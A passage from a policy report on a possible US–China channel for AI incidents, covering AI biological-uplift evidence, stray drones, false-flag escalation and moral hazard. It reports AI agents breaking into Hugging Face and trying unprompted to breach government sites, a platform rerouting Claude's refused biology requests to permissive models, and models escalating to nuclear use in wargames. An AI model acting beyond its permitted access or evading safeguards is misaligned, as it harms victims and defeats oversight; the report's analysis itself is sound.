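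American and Chinese officials could learn more by simulating an AI system's escape together, in the format RAND used in Europe. The system could escape from an American company in one session and a Chinese company in the next, so that each side had to decide when to tell the other and how to respond when told. Neither would have to reveal anything about a real model, and both would find out how many hours their own approvals take.

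## What a channel could do about an AI-assisted biological attack

Someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon may need the model only for planning, so by the time people fall ill there may be nothing left on a computer to shut down. An escaped AI agent, by contrast, keeps running, and engineers in either country can look for it. A warning about a biological attack has to reach people who can find the attacker or treat the victims, and most of those people don't work on AI.

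### How much AI helps

Early trials found that AI gave little help in planning biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over internet access alone, too small to be statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both tested models that are now very old.

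Later trials had different results for laboratory work and computer work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. AI did not significantly improve the 153 participants' ability to complete tasks related to virus research, though it helped them get modestly further. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked only on computers, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with just the internet. AI therefore seems to have made the computer work easier well before the laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones.

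Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that the company can't give the same assurance about its current models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block a wide range of biology questions. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed a lower threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still considers the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards and access controls.

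Apart from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, there is little public evidence about Chinese models. Reflection, an American developer, compared its Beam model with China's Kimi K3 before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used one model or the other to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable one would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

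Tests of a model alone can also miss what it could do with other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological programs may have abilities that neither shows when tested separately. Anyone can pair a downloaded model with such programs without the model's developer knowing.

### Which message should go where

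The word "biological emergency" covers several different messages, and an AI channel suits only some of them.

| Message | Best route | What an AI channel could add |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect is planning an attack | Intelligence services or police | A second route if those links are closed |
| Someone has placed a suspicious DNA order | DNA companies, then police | Very little |
| A model's safeguards have failed | The AI channel | Contact with regulators and testers |
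| A new pathogen has this genetic sequence | Disease control agencies and public databases | Very little |
| The attacker asked a model these questions | The AI channel, with health specialists | Facts that only a developer may have |
| Our government did not cause the outbreak | The leaders' link, then outside investigators | A developer's records |

### Before an attack

AI companies sometimes see a plot before any government does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the leaders met in September 2026, mentions a Google report about one user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. If such a user were in the other country, the most useful facts to share would be the user's name and location. A police or intelligence officer could act on these immediately, while an AI official would have to find someone to pass them to. American intelligence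 agencies already send such warnings to rivals, including Russia and Iran.

The police route between Washington and Beijing is less dependable. China suspended cooperation on transnational crime and legal assistance in August 2022, and it is unclear how fully either has resumed. An incident channel would be a useful second route if its duty officers knew whom to call at the Ministry of Public Security. If intelligence and police links would achieve nine-tenths of the benefit anyway, the AI channel's yearly saving in the illustrative calculation would fall from $500 million to $50 million.

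Suspicious DNA orders need different specialists, the staff of companies that make synthetic DNA. They can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it, and ask the customer questions. Most odd orders turn out to come from ordinary researchers. But a customer refused by one company can try another, perhaps abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers. Extending this sharing to Chinese companies would help more than asking the two governments to discuss individual orders.

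An AI channel is the natural way to warn the other side that a model's safeguards have failed. If American testers found that a Chinese model would answer dangerous questions, they could name the model, its version and the general kind of failure without sharing the prompts that exposed it. This would fall within Singer's limits on what the two sides should share.

A developer can fix a model on its own servers within hours or days. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can only stop distributing the faulty version and ask hosting sites to remove it. MacCarthy and Schonander describe securing such models as an unsolved technical problem that both countries could work on. They also warn Washington not to use safety talks to press China to abandon open models. Beijing might well see a request to withdraw a popular Chinese model as such pressure, so it would help if the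 Shanghai laboratory could repeat the test first.

A single company's safeguards can also push a determined user towards a competitor. In one case that Anthropic describes, a platform served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Claude refused to help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus spread more easily. The platform's developer then built a way to send refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Warnings between companies were probably faster here than a government channel would have been, but American and Chinese companies don't have a similar habit of warning each other.

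### During an outbreak

Doctors facing a new disease need its genetic sequence, samples, and the results of drug and vaccine tests. The American and Chinese disease control agencies have staff who can use this information, and the two agencies still hold regular exchanges. Laboratories can also publish a sequence in an open database, which makes it available to every country at once. An AI channel would not remove the main obstacle to sharing in January 2020, an order forbidding Chinese laboratories to publish without permission.

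A channel's one distinctive contribution would be access to an attacker's conversations with a model. Health specialists could learn from them what the attacker had been trying to make before laboratories worked it out. If an outbreak grew as fast as the early one in Wuhan, identifying the threat two days sooner would mean responding when the outbreak was about 30% smaller. The model's developer would first have to find the conversations, and a government would have to let foreign specialists read the relevant parts, probably with the most dangerous details removed.

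Often no record of the conversations would exist. The platform in Anthropic's case used a service that did not store their content, and a developer receives no record when someone runs its model on their own computer. As downloadable models improve, this use of the channel will become less valuable.

### After an outbreak

A government's denial that it caused an outbreak is the hardest message to make convincing. Some diseases are so widespread that a deliberate release would look natural at first, and evidence that it was deliberate might still not show who was responsible.

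The United States has had difficulty tracing a biological attack on its own territory. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but did not name him publicly until August 2008, shortly after his death. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If similar letters had arrived in Beijing, an American assurance in the first week would have been sincere, but it would have omitted the most important fact, the suspected link to a US Army laboratory, because nobody yet knew of it.

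The anthrax case also makes it harder to distinguish a state's weapon from an individual's. If the FBI was right, the attacker acted alone but got his material and skills from a government job, which would have done little to reassure China.

An assurance of this kind should come from a president, since a technical office can't speak for the whole government. Evidence for it should go to investigators whom both sides can question. The United Nations Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, though they need permission to enter the country concerned. A developer's records might help them trace a suspect, but if one government supplied those records through its own channel, the other could easily dismiss them as fabricated.

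### Existing biosecurity contacts

American and Chinese scientists have already agreed on some rules of conduct. In July 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The topics of their ten principles include ethical standards, training, the management of risky research and the publication of results. The guidelines are voluntary and provide no procedure for an emergency. But the partners finished them while the American and Chinese governments were trading accusations about the origin of COVID-19, so scientists from the two countries can discuss biosecurity even during a political dispute about it.

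Unofficial meetings have a longer history. Before the pandemic, the two countries' science academies held workshops on emerging infections and laboratory safety, including one in Harbin in January 2019. More recent meetings have also covered AI. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including one against systems that would substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In the Brookings interview, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, discussed the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks.

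Screening of DNA orders depends heavily on companies in both countries. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered his officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sets general controls on risky biotechnology but doesn't specify how DNA companies should screen orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, asks its members to check both sequences and customers. One founder, GenScript, has large operations in both Nanjing and New Jersey. This link has also come under suspicion. In 2024, members of the House committee on competition with China asked American intelligence officials to look into GenScript's ties to the Chinese state.

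Biology is not a confirmed item on the AI Dialogue's agenda. Neither passage quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions it. Before the September talks, The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that American plans centred on cyberattacks. Biological weapons could easily fit within both the protocol on non-state actors that the two sides discussed in May and Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models.

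MacCarthy and Schonander put biological weapons on their short list of topics and suggest that officials contact each other between meetings about urgent developments. Paul Triolo, an analyst they quote, would go further and have the governments define red lines for biosecurity, but MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too ambitious for now. Singer adds that many countries will need to act to improve physical security at biological laboratories, with the United States and China laying the groundwork.

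### Whether either side would believe the other

Accusations about biological weapons have damaged US–China relations for more than 70 years. During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease with infected insects. Soviet documents published in 1998 indicate that the evidence was faked. In March 2020 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, and many American politicians blamed a Chinese laboratory. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon, but the argument continued. In 2022 China was the only country to support Russia's failed call for a Security Council investigation of alleged American weapons work in Ukraine.

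AI could deepen the suspicion. Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that Beijing might revise its view of American intentions if Washington sought superiority in AI while denying China a technology with biological uses. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one dispute into another. American policy supports Paxton's worry to some extent. MacCarthy and Schonander report that, as of July 2026, the government let only approved American users work with Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's public safeguards. Chinese officials could see this as sensible protection against terrorists, or as a way for Americans to keep the most useful biological tool for themselves.

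Even an honest scientist may be unable to settle such doubts, because a Chinese or American virologist could sincerely deny that a weapons programme existed and be wrong. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of people in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Advocates of a channel reply that terrorists and lone attackers threaten both countries. This is a good argument for sharing a tip about a suspect, which police can check themselves. It is weaker once an outbreak has begun and nobody knows who started it, because the receiving government would mainly want to know whether the attacker really was a third party.

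The cases Anthropic chose to publish are also a poor fit for the reply. All five involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported research, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. In a separate 30-day search for activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has not named the countries. If Washington sent Beijing such a finding about a Chinese institute, Beijing would take it as an accusation, however politely worded. Elmgren and Koh's rule that accusations between states should go elsewhere would protect the channel, but it would also exclude much of what AI companies are now finding.

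During an outbreak, the most useful messages are those the receiver can check in its own laboratories. Chinese scientists could compare a pathogen sequence from the United States with samples from their own patients within a day or two, and they could repeat an American test of a drug. They could use both even if their government suspected the United States of starting the outbreak.

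## Accidental escalation and incidents staged by third parties

A virologist may have a day or two to check a sequence from a rival country, but the captain of a Chinese warship would have at most 20 minutes to decide whether to sink an unknown boat approaching at 30 knots from ten nautical miles away.

Two sorts of incident could lead a country to retaliate against a rival that meant no harm. The first is an accident, such as Ruhl's example of an American autonomous craft malfunctioning near Chinese forces in the South China Sea. Washington would know that the craft was American and would have to admit it. The second is a false flag, in which a third party uses AI to attack one country and make the other look guilty. The innocent government may then know no more than the victim does.

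### A drone boat out of control

Autonomous boats sometimes fail. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it.

If this happened near Chinese ships, the American operators might at first know only that they had lost contact with the boat. They could truthfully say that they had not ordered an attack, but an attacker could make the same claim. Their denial would be much more convincing if they also gave up advantages an attacker would want to keep. They could report the boat's last position and course, say whether it was armed, order the rest of the swarm to withdraw, and tell the Chinese that they were free to sink the boat.

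The US Navy would be reluctant to give that permission, since the wreck might contain secret equipment. But governments seem to tolerate losing machines. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames that players reacted more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate.

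A message to Beijing might not reach the captain within 20 minutes, so the fastest warning would come from the autonomous boat itself. Sailors already have a signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre, two black balls by day or two red lights at night. The boat could show those lights and broadcast a radio warning whenever it lost contact with its operators. The Chinese crew that took an American underwater drone in 2016 ignored requests to return it, but this warning would only require a crew to hear it.

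Ruhl mentions an American commission's proposal for an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the US and Soviet navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance and signal their intentions. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition between the US and China. A new agreement could set the warning signal in advance and specify when one side may destroy the other's stray drone.

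### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a third country might deliberately start a nuclear war between the superpowers. Herman Kahn discussed this scenario, called "catalytic war", in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. For instance, a desperate government might fire a missile from a submarine and leave Washington to assume that the missile was Soviet.

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges that many people thought a third party could not workably provoke a nuclear war between the superpowers. The third party would have needed a nuclear weapon or something nearly as shocking, and the victim would have had to strike back before investigating. Once both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a first attack, neither needed to rush its response. The third party also risked destruction if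 anyone discovered its role.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that digital technology has made catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting, more plausible. A terrorist group might find this easier than obtaining a bomb of its own. His summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point opens with a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The case shows that a crude fake can draw a public threat from a minister, though this one did not bring the two countries close to war.

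AI makes such fakes easier to make and more convincing. In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. A program that can write in any hacker's style could also plant false clues throughout an attack, whereas a human forger might copy only the most obvious one. AI can also help investigators find inconsistencies, so it isn't clear whether forgers or investigators gain more.

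An article in War on the Rocks argues that shorter decision times and disinformation together create new paths to accidental and catalytic escalation. Governments outside the two superpowers have similar concerns. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations in 2025, where participants worried about armed groups obtaining AI-enabled weapons and about escalation involving nuclear states.

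AI could also cause a catalytic incident that nobody planned. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of these actions but could not tell whose model was responsible. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

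Both companies were American, so nobody had to ask whether a foreign government was responsible. But OpenAI's agents also tried, without instructions, to break into government and university websites, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). If an agent did this to a Chinese ministry, the ministry's engineers would have good reason to suspect American spies. Knowing which country the model came from would not show who was responsible, because attackers anywhere can download open models. Hugging Face used a Chinese one in its defence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

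### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while American forces were preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum. FBI agents searched the Californians' homes about three weeks after the first break-ins.

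In 1998, teenagers broke into US military computers in a case investigators called Solar Sunrise. They routed their traffic through other countries to hide themselves, not to frame Iraq, but officials suspected Iraq because the United States was preparing for possible strikes there. An AI agent could cause the same confusion by renting a server in a country that draws suspicion during a crisis.

The Olympic Destroyer malware damaged the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Its makers set out to mislead investigators. Within days, researchers had found features in it associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

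The security company Kaspersky first suspected Lazarus, a North Korean group, because the malware contained a Rich header identical to one known from Lazarus malware. A Rich header is a hidden record of the tools used to build a program. But the attackers' apparent motives didn't fit Lazarus, so Kaspersky's researchers checked the header against the code by hand and found that the two didn't match. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from older Lazarus malware, and published this finding on 8 March, four weeks after the ceremony. American and British officials later blamed Russian military intelligence.

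False clues can also help a guilty government deny an accusation. Rascagneres and Lee, researchers at the networking company Cisco, warned that it could cite other people's mistaken conclusions. After Olympic Destroyer, Moscow could point to experts who had blamed North Korea. The researchers also doubted that software evidence alone could identify the attacker, so the most convincing evidence may be secret intelligence that the accuser won't share.

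Neither mistake led to military retaliation, partly because the damage was limited and the victims could take weeks to investigate. A false-flag attack that shut down a city's hospitals or blinded a warning satellite would leave much less time.

### The Chinese ship of 2026

The closest known US–China case arose from an AI-assisted error within the US military, with no stray drone or third party involved. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write the report. Military aircraft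 were already in the air when officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026).

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". This claim is hard to judge because the sources were anonymous and nobody knows how the Chinese crew or government would have reacted to a boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

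An older case suggests that a call to Beijing would have achieved little. In the summer of 1993, Washington said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, which China denied. The United States had all the channels it needed to talk to China, but American officials did not believe the denial until weeks later, when Saudi officials searched the ship in the port of Dammam with American experts present and found none of the chemicals.

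In 2026 American officials found the error by checking their own report more closely. They would have had reason not to ask China about the cargo, because asking would have warned real smugglers. An incident channel would probably have been more useful after a mistaken boarding, to admit the error and tell China the boarding party's orders. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University quoted by Feng, argues that crisis mechanisms need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. In this case Washington could have explained the mistake without revealing anything about the chatbot.

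### Why "it was not us" is weak evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose American officials are 70% sure that China is responsible for a cyberattack. A guilty government would deny it 90% of the time, and an innocent one would always do so. In 100 such cases, China would be guilty in 70 and deny it in 63 of them, and it would be innocent in 30 and deny it in all 30. So 63 of the 93 denials, about 68%, would come from a guilty government, and a denial would lower the officials' belief by only about two percentage points.

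Suppose that China provides evidence that an innocent government could always produce but a guilty one could produce only 20% of the time. The 100 cases would include 14 guilty governments with such evidence and 30 innocent ones, so the probability that China was guilty would fall to 14 in 44, or about 32%. If Washington would retaliate only when it was more than half sure of China's guilt, the evidence would prevent an attack that the denial would not.

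The table gives these results along with some variations. All start from a belief of 70%, and the percentages are illustrative.

| What China does | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Belief in guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies responsibility | 90% | 100% | 68% |
| Doesn't answer | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Gives evidence that any innocent government would have | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Gives evidence that only half of innocent governments would have | 20% | 50% | 48% |
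| Fails to give that evidence | 80% | 50% | 79% |

If China didn't answer an urgent call, American officials would probably worry more than they should. China has often refused such calls for reasons unrelated to guilt, so another refusal would be very weak evidence of guilt.

The last row is a problem for a government that has been framed. It might have no records of an attack it took no part in, and if the victim demands proof, failing to provide any makes the government look guiltier. A skilled forger makes this worse by raising the victim's initial suspicion. If American officials began 95% sure of the government's guilt, the same evidence that lowered their confidence from 70% to 32% would still leave them 79% sure.

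### Messages the receiver can check

A channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore be most useful for carrying evidence. If an attack had passed through servers in China, Beijing could offer the servers' records, or shut the machines down at a time announced beforehand so that the victim's engineers could see whether the attack stopped. A developer could match its records with the victim's, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face. In the South China Sea, the evidence would be the drone's position and the visible withdrawal of the other boats. When Johnson explained his aircraft's movements to Kosygin after the attack on USS Liberty, Soviet ships nearby could watch the aircraft.

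A message can also give investigators time. Beijing could ask Washington to delay retaliation for 12 hours while engineers collected records, and say exactly when it would send them. Even a guilty government could make that request, but it would have to deliver something by the deadline or lose credibility. The delay should also do the victim little harm, because Washington could still repair its networks and keep its forces ready.

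Elmgren and Koh propose using other channels for attacks that one state attributes to the other, but this rule works poorly for incidents staged by third parties. A good false flag looks like an attack by the other state, so the rule would keep it off the AI emergency channel, whose technical staff could expose it. It would be better to let either side report an incident of unknown origin and keep exchanging technical facts until the attribution is settled, while leaders make any accusations elsewhere.

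### What wargames suggest about escalation

Extra time is only useful if leaders are willing to wait. Some evidence suggests that people are fairly patient about cyberattacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with similar effects. But in a wargame that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That was a single game, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how common it is.

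Schneider's team gave five AI models control of countries in fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan, according to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Almost all of the models tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons. They included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old. A later study by Schneider and her colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive.

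In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 86% of the games, a simulated accident made an action more severe than the model had intended. The other model could see the action but not the intention, much as a Chinese captain would see an American drone stray without knowing whether it was deliberate.

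Both governments say they want humans involved in any decision to go to war, so these results matter more for the advice officers may get from AI systems during a crisis than for the prospect of a model making that decision. None of the experiments tested what an incident channel would add. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by presenting several groups of officials with the same staged attack. Some groups would receive only a denial from the accused country, while others would also receive records they could check.

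### Lies and forgeries on the line

A government can also use a trusted channel to deceive. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, met regularly with the president's brother, Robert Kennedy. Bolshakov passed on assurances that Soviet weapons in Cuba were purely defensive, although nuclear missiles were on their way there. He may not have known the truth. The Kennedys largely stopped relying on him after they saw photographs of the missile sites.

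A false report of a malfunction can ruin a channel, so a government has reason to save that lie for an occasion that matters enough, such as the start of a war over Taiwan. An attacker could gain a valuable hour by reporting that some of its drones had malfunctioned. A commander who receives such a report can reasonably hold fire and move ships out of the way, but should not switch off the ships' defences.

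Third parties can send false messages too. On 28 November 2008, while terrorists were still attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison, who used a telephone and no AI. Condoleezza Rice, then the US secretary of state, recalls in her memoir that she reached Mukherjee during the war scare while he was out campaigning. He denied that India was about to start a war, asking whether he would have left Delhi if it were, and Rice could check that he was away.

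A channel should therefore let the receiver confirm who sent each message. The two governments could exchange secret keys by courier, much as Washington and Moscow delivered encryption tapes through their embassies. Each message would carry a code that only someone with the key could calculate, and changing a single word of the message would make the code wrong. Delivering keys by hand would also avoid relying on public-key cryptography, which would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project, CATALINK, to build a crisis communications system that would keep working when other networks fail.

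Authentication shows only that a message came from the right terminal. An intruder who had taken over that terminal, whether a person or an AI agent, could send false messages with valid codes. If a message asked for something drastic, such as not responding to an apparent attack, the receiving officer should call back over a separate line and speak to someone they already knew. With a drone boat 20 minutes away, there would be time for one such call, provided someone answered.

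## Whether crisis lines encourage risk-taking

A captain who knows someone will answer his call may sail closer to the other side's ships. Chinese scholars and officials have raised this possibility for years, and some cite it as a reason to be wary of crisis lines and rules for military encounters.

### Seatbelts for speeders

American and Chinese forces meet at sea and in the air thousands of times a year, nearly always closer to China than to the United States. In CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023), Hu Bo explains that, to Beijing, a code of conduct for these encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders", because it would help Washington manage the risks of operations that China wants it to stop.

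Chinese officials have been blunter. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", according to VOA. That June Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said warships and fighters should stay away from other countries' territory and asked, "What's the point of going there?" (PBS, *China defends its actions in warship incident*). International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) quotes a Chinese expert as saying, "Don't come, and then it will be safe."

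The argument covers both rules and hotlines, because rules about safe distances make a patrol less likely to end in a collision and a hotline limits the repercussions if one happens. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of wanting a hotline to talk their way out of those repercussions. Jake Rinaldi writes in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* that Beijing may fear that American ships might pass closer to reefs that China claims and reconnaissance flights might become more frequent, because Washington could calm any resulting crisis and carry on as before.

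China also gets less from such arrangements, which mostly protect Americans because Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, says in remarks published by CISS that the American military uses "safety" to mean the safety of ships, aircraft and crews, while the Chinese military uses it to mean the security of China's sovereignty and interests.

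Yet several of the people who describe the objection still want better crisis management. Hu has called for a line between theatre commanders, and would begin with rules for the uncontested high seas. Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, says the standard Chinese answer to American requests for a safe distance is "You are safest when you stay away", then argues for a long list of confidence-building measures. Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, report that another scholar, Zhang Tuosheng, considers stronger crisis management the top priority in relations with the United States. The objection may be right, but it is also at least partly a bargaining position in a dispute over patrols.

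### The same argument about AI

A company that expects two governments to contain an escaped agent has a little less reason to delay a risky test, and the governments have less reason to slow their companies if they expect to contain the damage. Competition could make this worse, because each side would fear that the other was using the extra protection to move faster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, notes that people can offset safety gains even without competitors, but competition often exaggerates the effect.

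Economic theory gives the worry some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A channel that made disasters less harmful could therefore push firms towards racing, though a 5% reduction in harm would presumably matter only if they were already close to the point where racing becomes sustainable. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms in the model to keep to a slower pace, so the channel might make restraint easier if incident reports revealed something about each side's AI models.

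In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people paid surprisingly little attention to the size of the risk. The 338 participants played competing companies in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback that would wipe out their winnings, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

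Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. Whether the rival had just chosen Unsafe predicted their choices better, and players who had fallen behind also took more chances. These last two findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered hypotheses. If laboratories behave similarly, a channel that slightly softened a disaster would hardly change their pace, but news of a rival's breakthrough would. However, the experiment tested only risk to the players themselves, and an escaped model would also harm people outside the race.

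### Moral hazard and car safety

Insurance can make people less careful, a problem insurers call moral hazard. A driver whose policy pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully, so insurers usually make customers pay the first part of each claim and charge more to people who claim often. A crisis channel has no similar penalty for carelessness, but it also doesn't compensate governments for the damage.

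The best-known evidence on how people respond to protection comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and stronger windscreens, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He thought that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks. Fewer occupants died, but more pedestrians and other people outside the cars did.

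Other researchers soon disputed this.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Robertson, 1977 | Criticised Peltzman's analysis; other studies had found that belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths |
| Crandall and Graham, 1984 | Some extra risk-taking, swamped by the benefits of the engineering |
| Garbacz, 1985 | Little or no extra risk-taking |
| Chirinko and Harper, 1993 | Substantial extra risk-taking, imprecisely measured |

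The full sources are Robertson (1977), *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*; Crandall and Graham (1984), *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*; Garbacz (1985), *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*; and Chirinko and Harper (1993), *Buckle up or slow down?* Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data. Such data can't show whether the people in the safer cars were the ones who started driving worse.

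Racing drivers may be a closer match for rival governments, since they gain directly from going faster than their competitors. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if they had an accident, the part of the danger that an emergency channel mostly affects.

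When driving becomes safer, ordinary motorists seem to take more risks, but this cancels only part of the safety gain. The people most exposed to the added risk are often outside the car, and Chinese officers see themselves in roughly that position when an American patrol passes.

### The stability–instability paradox

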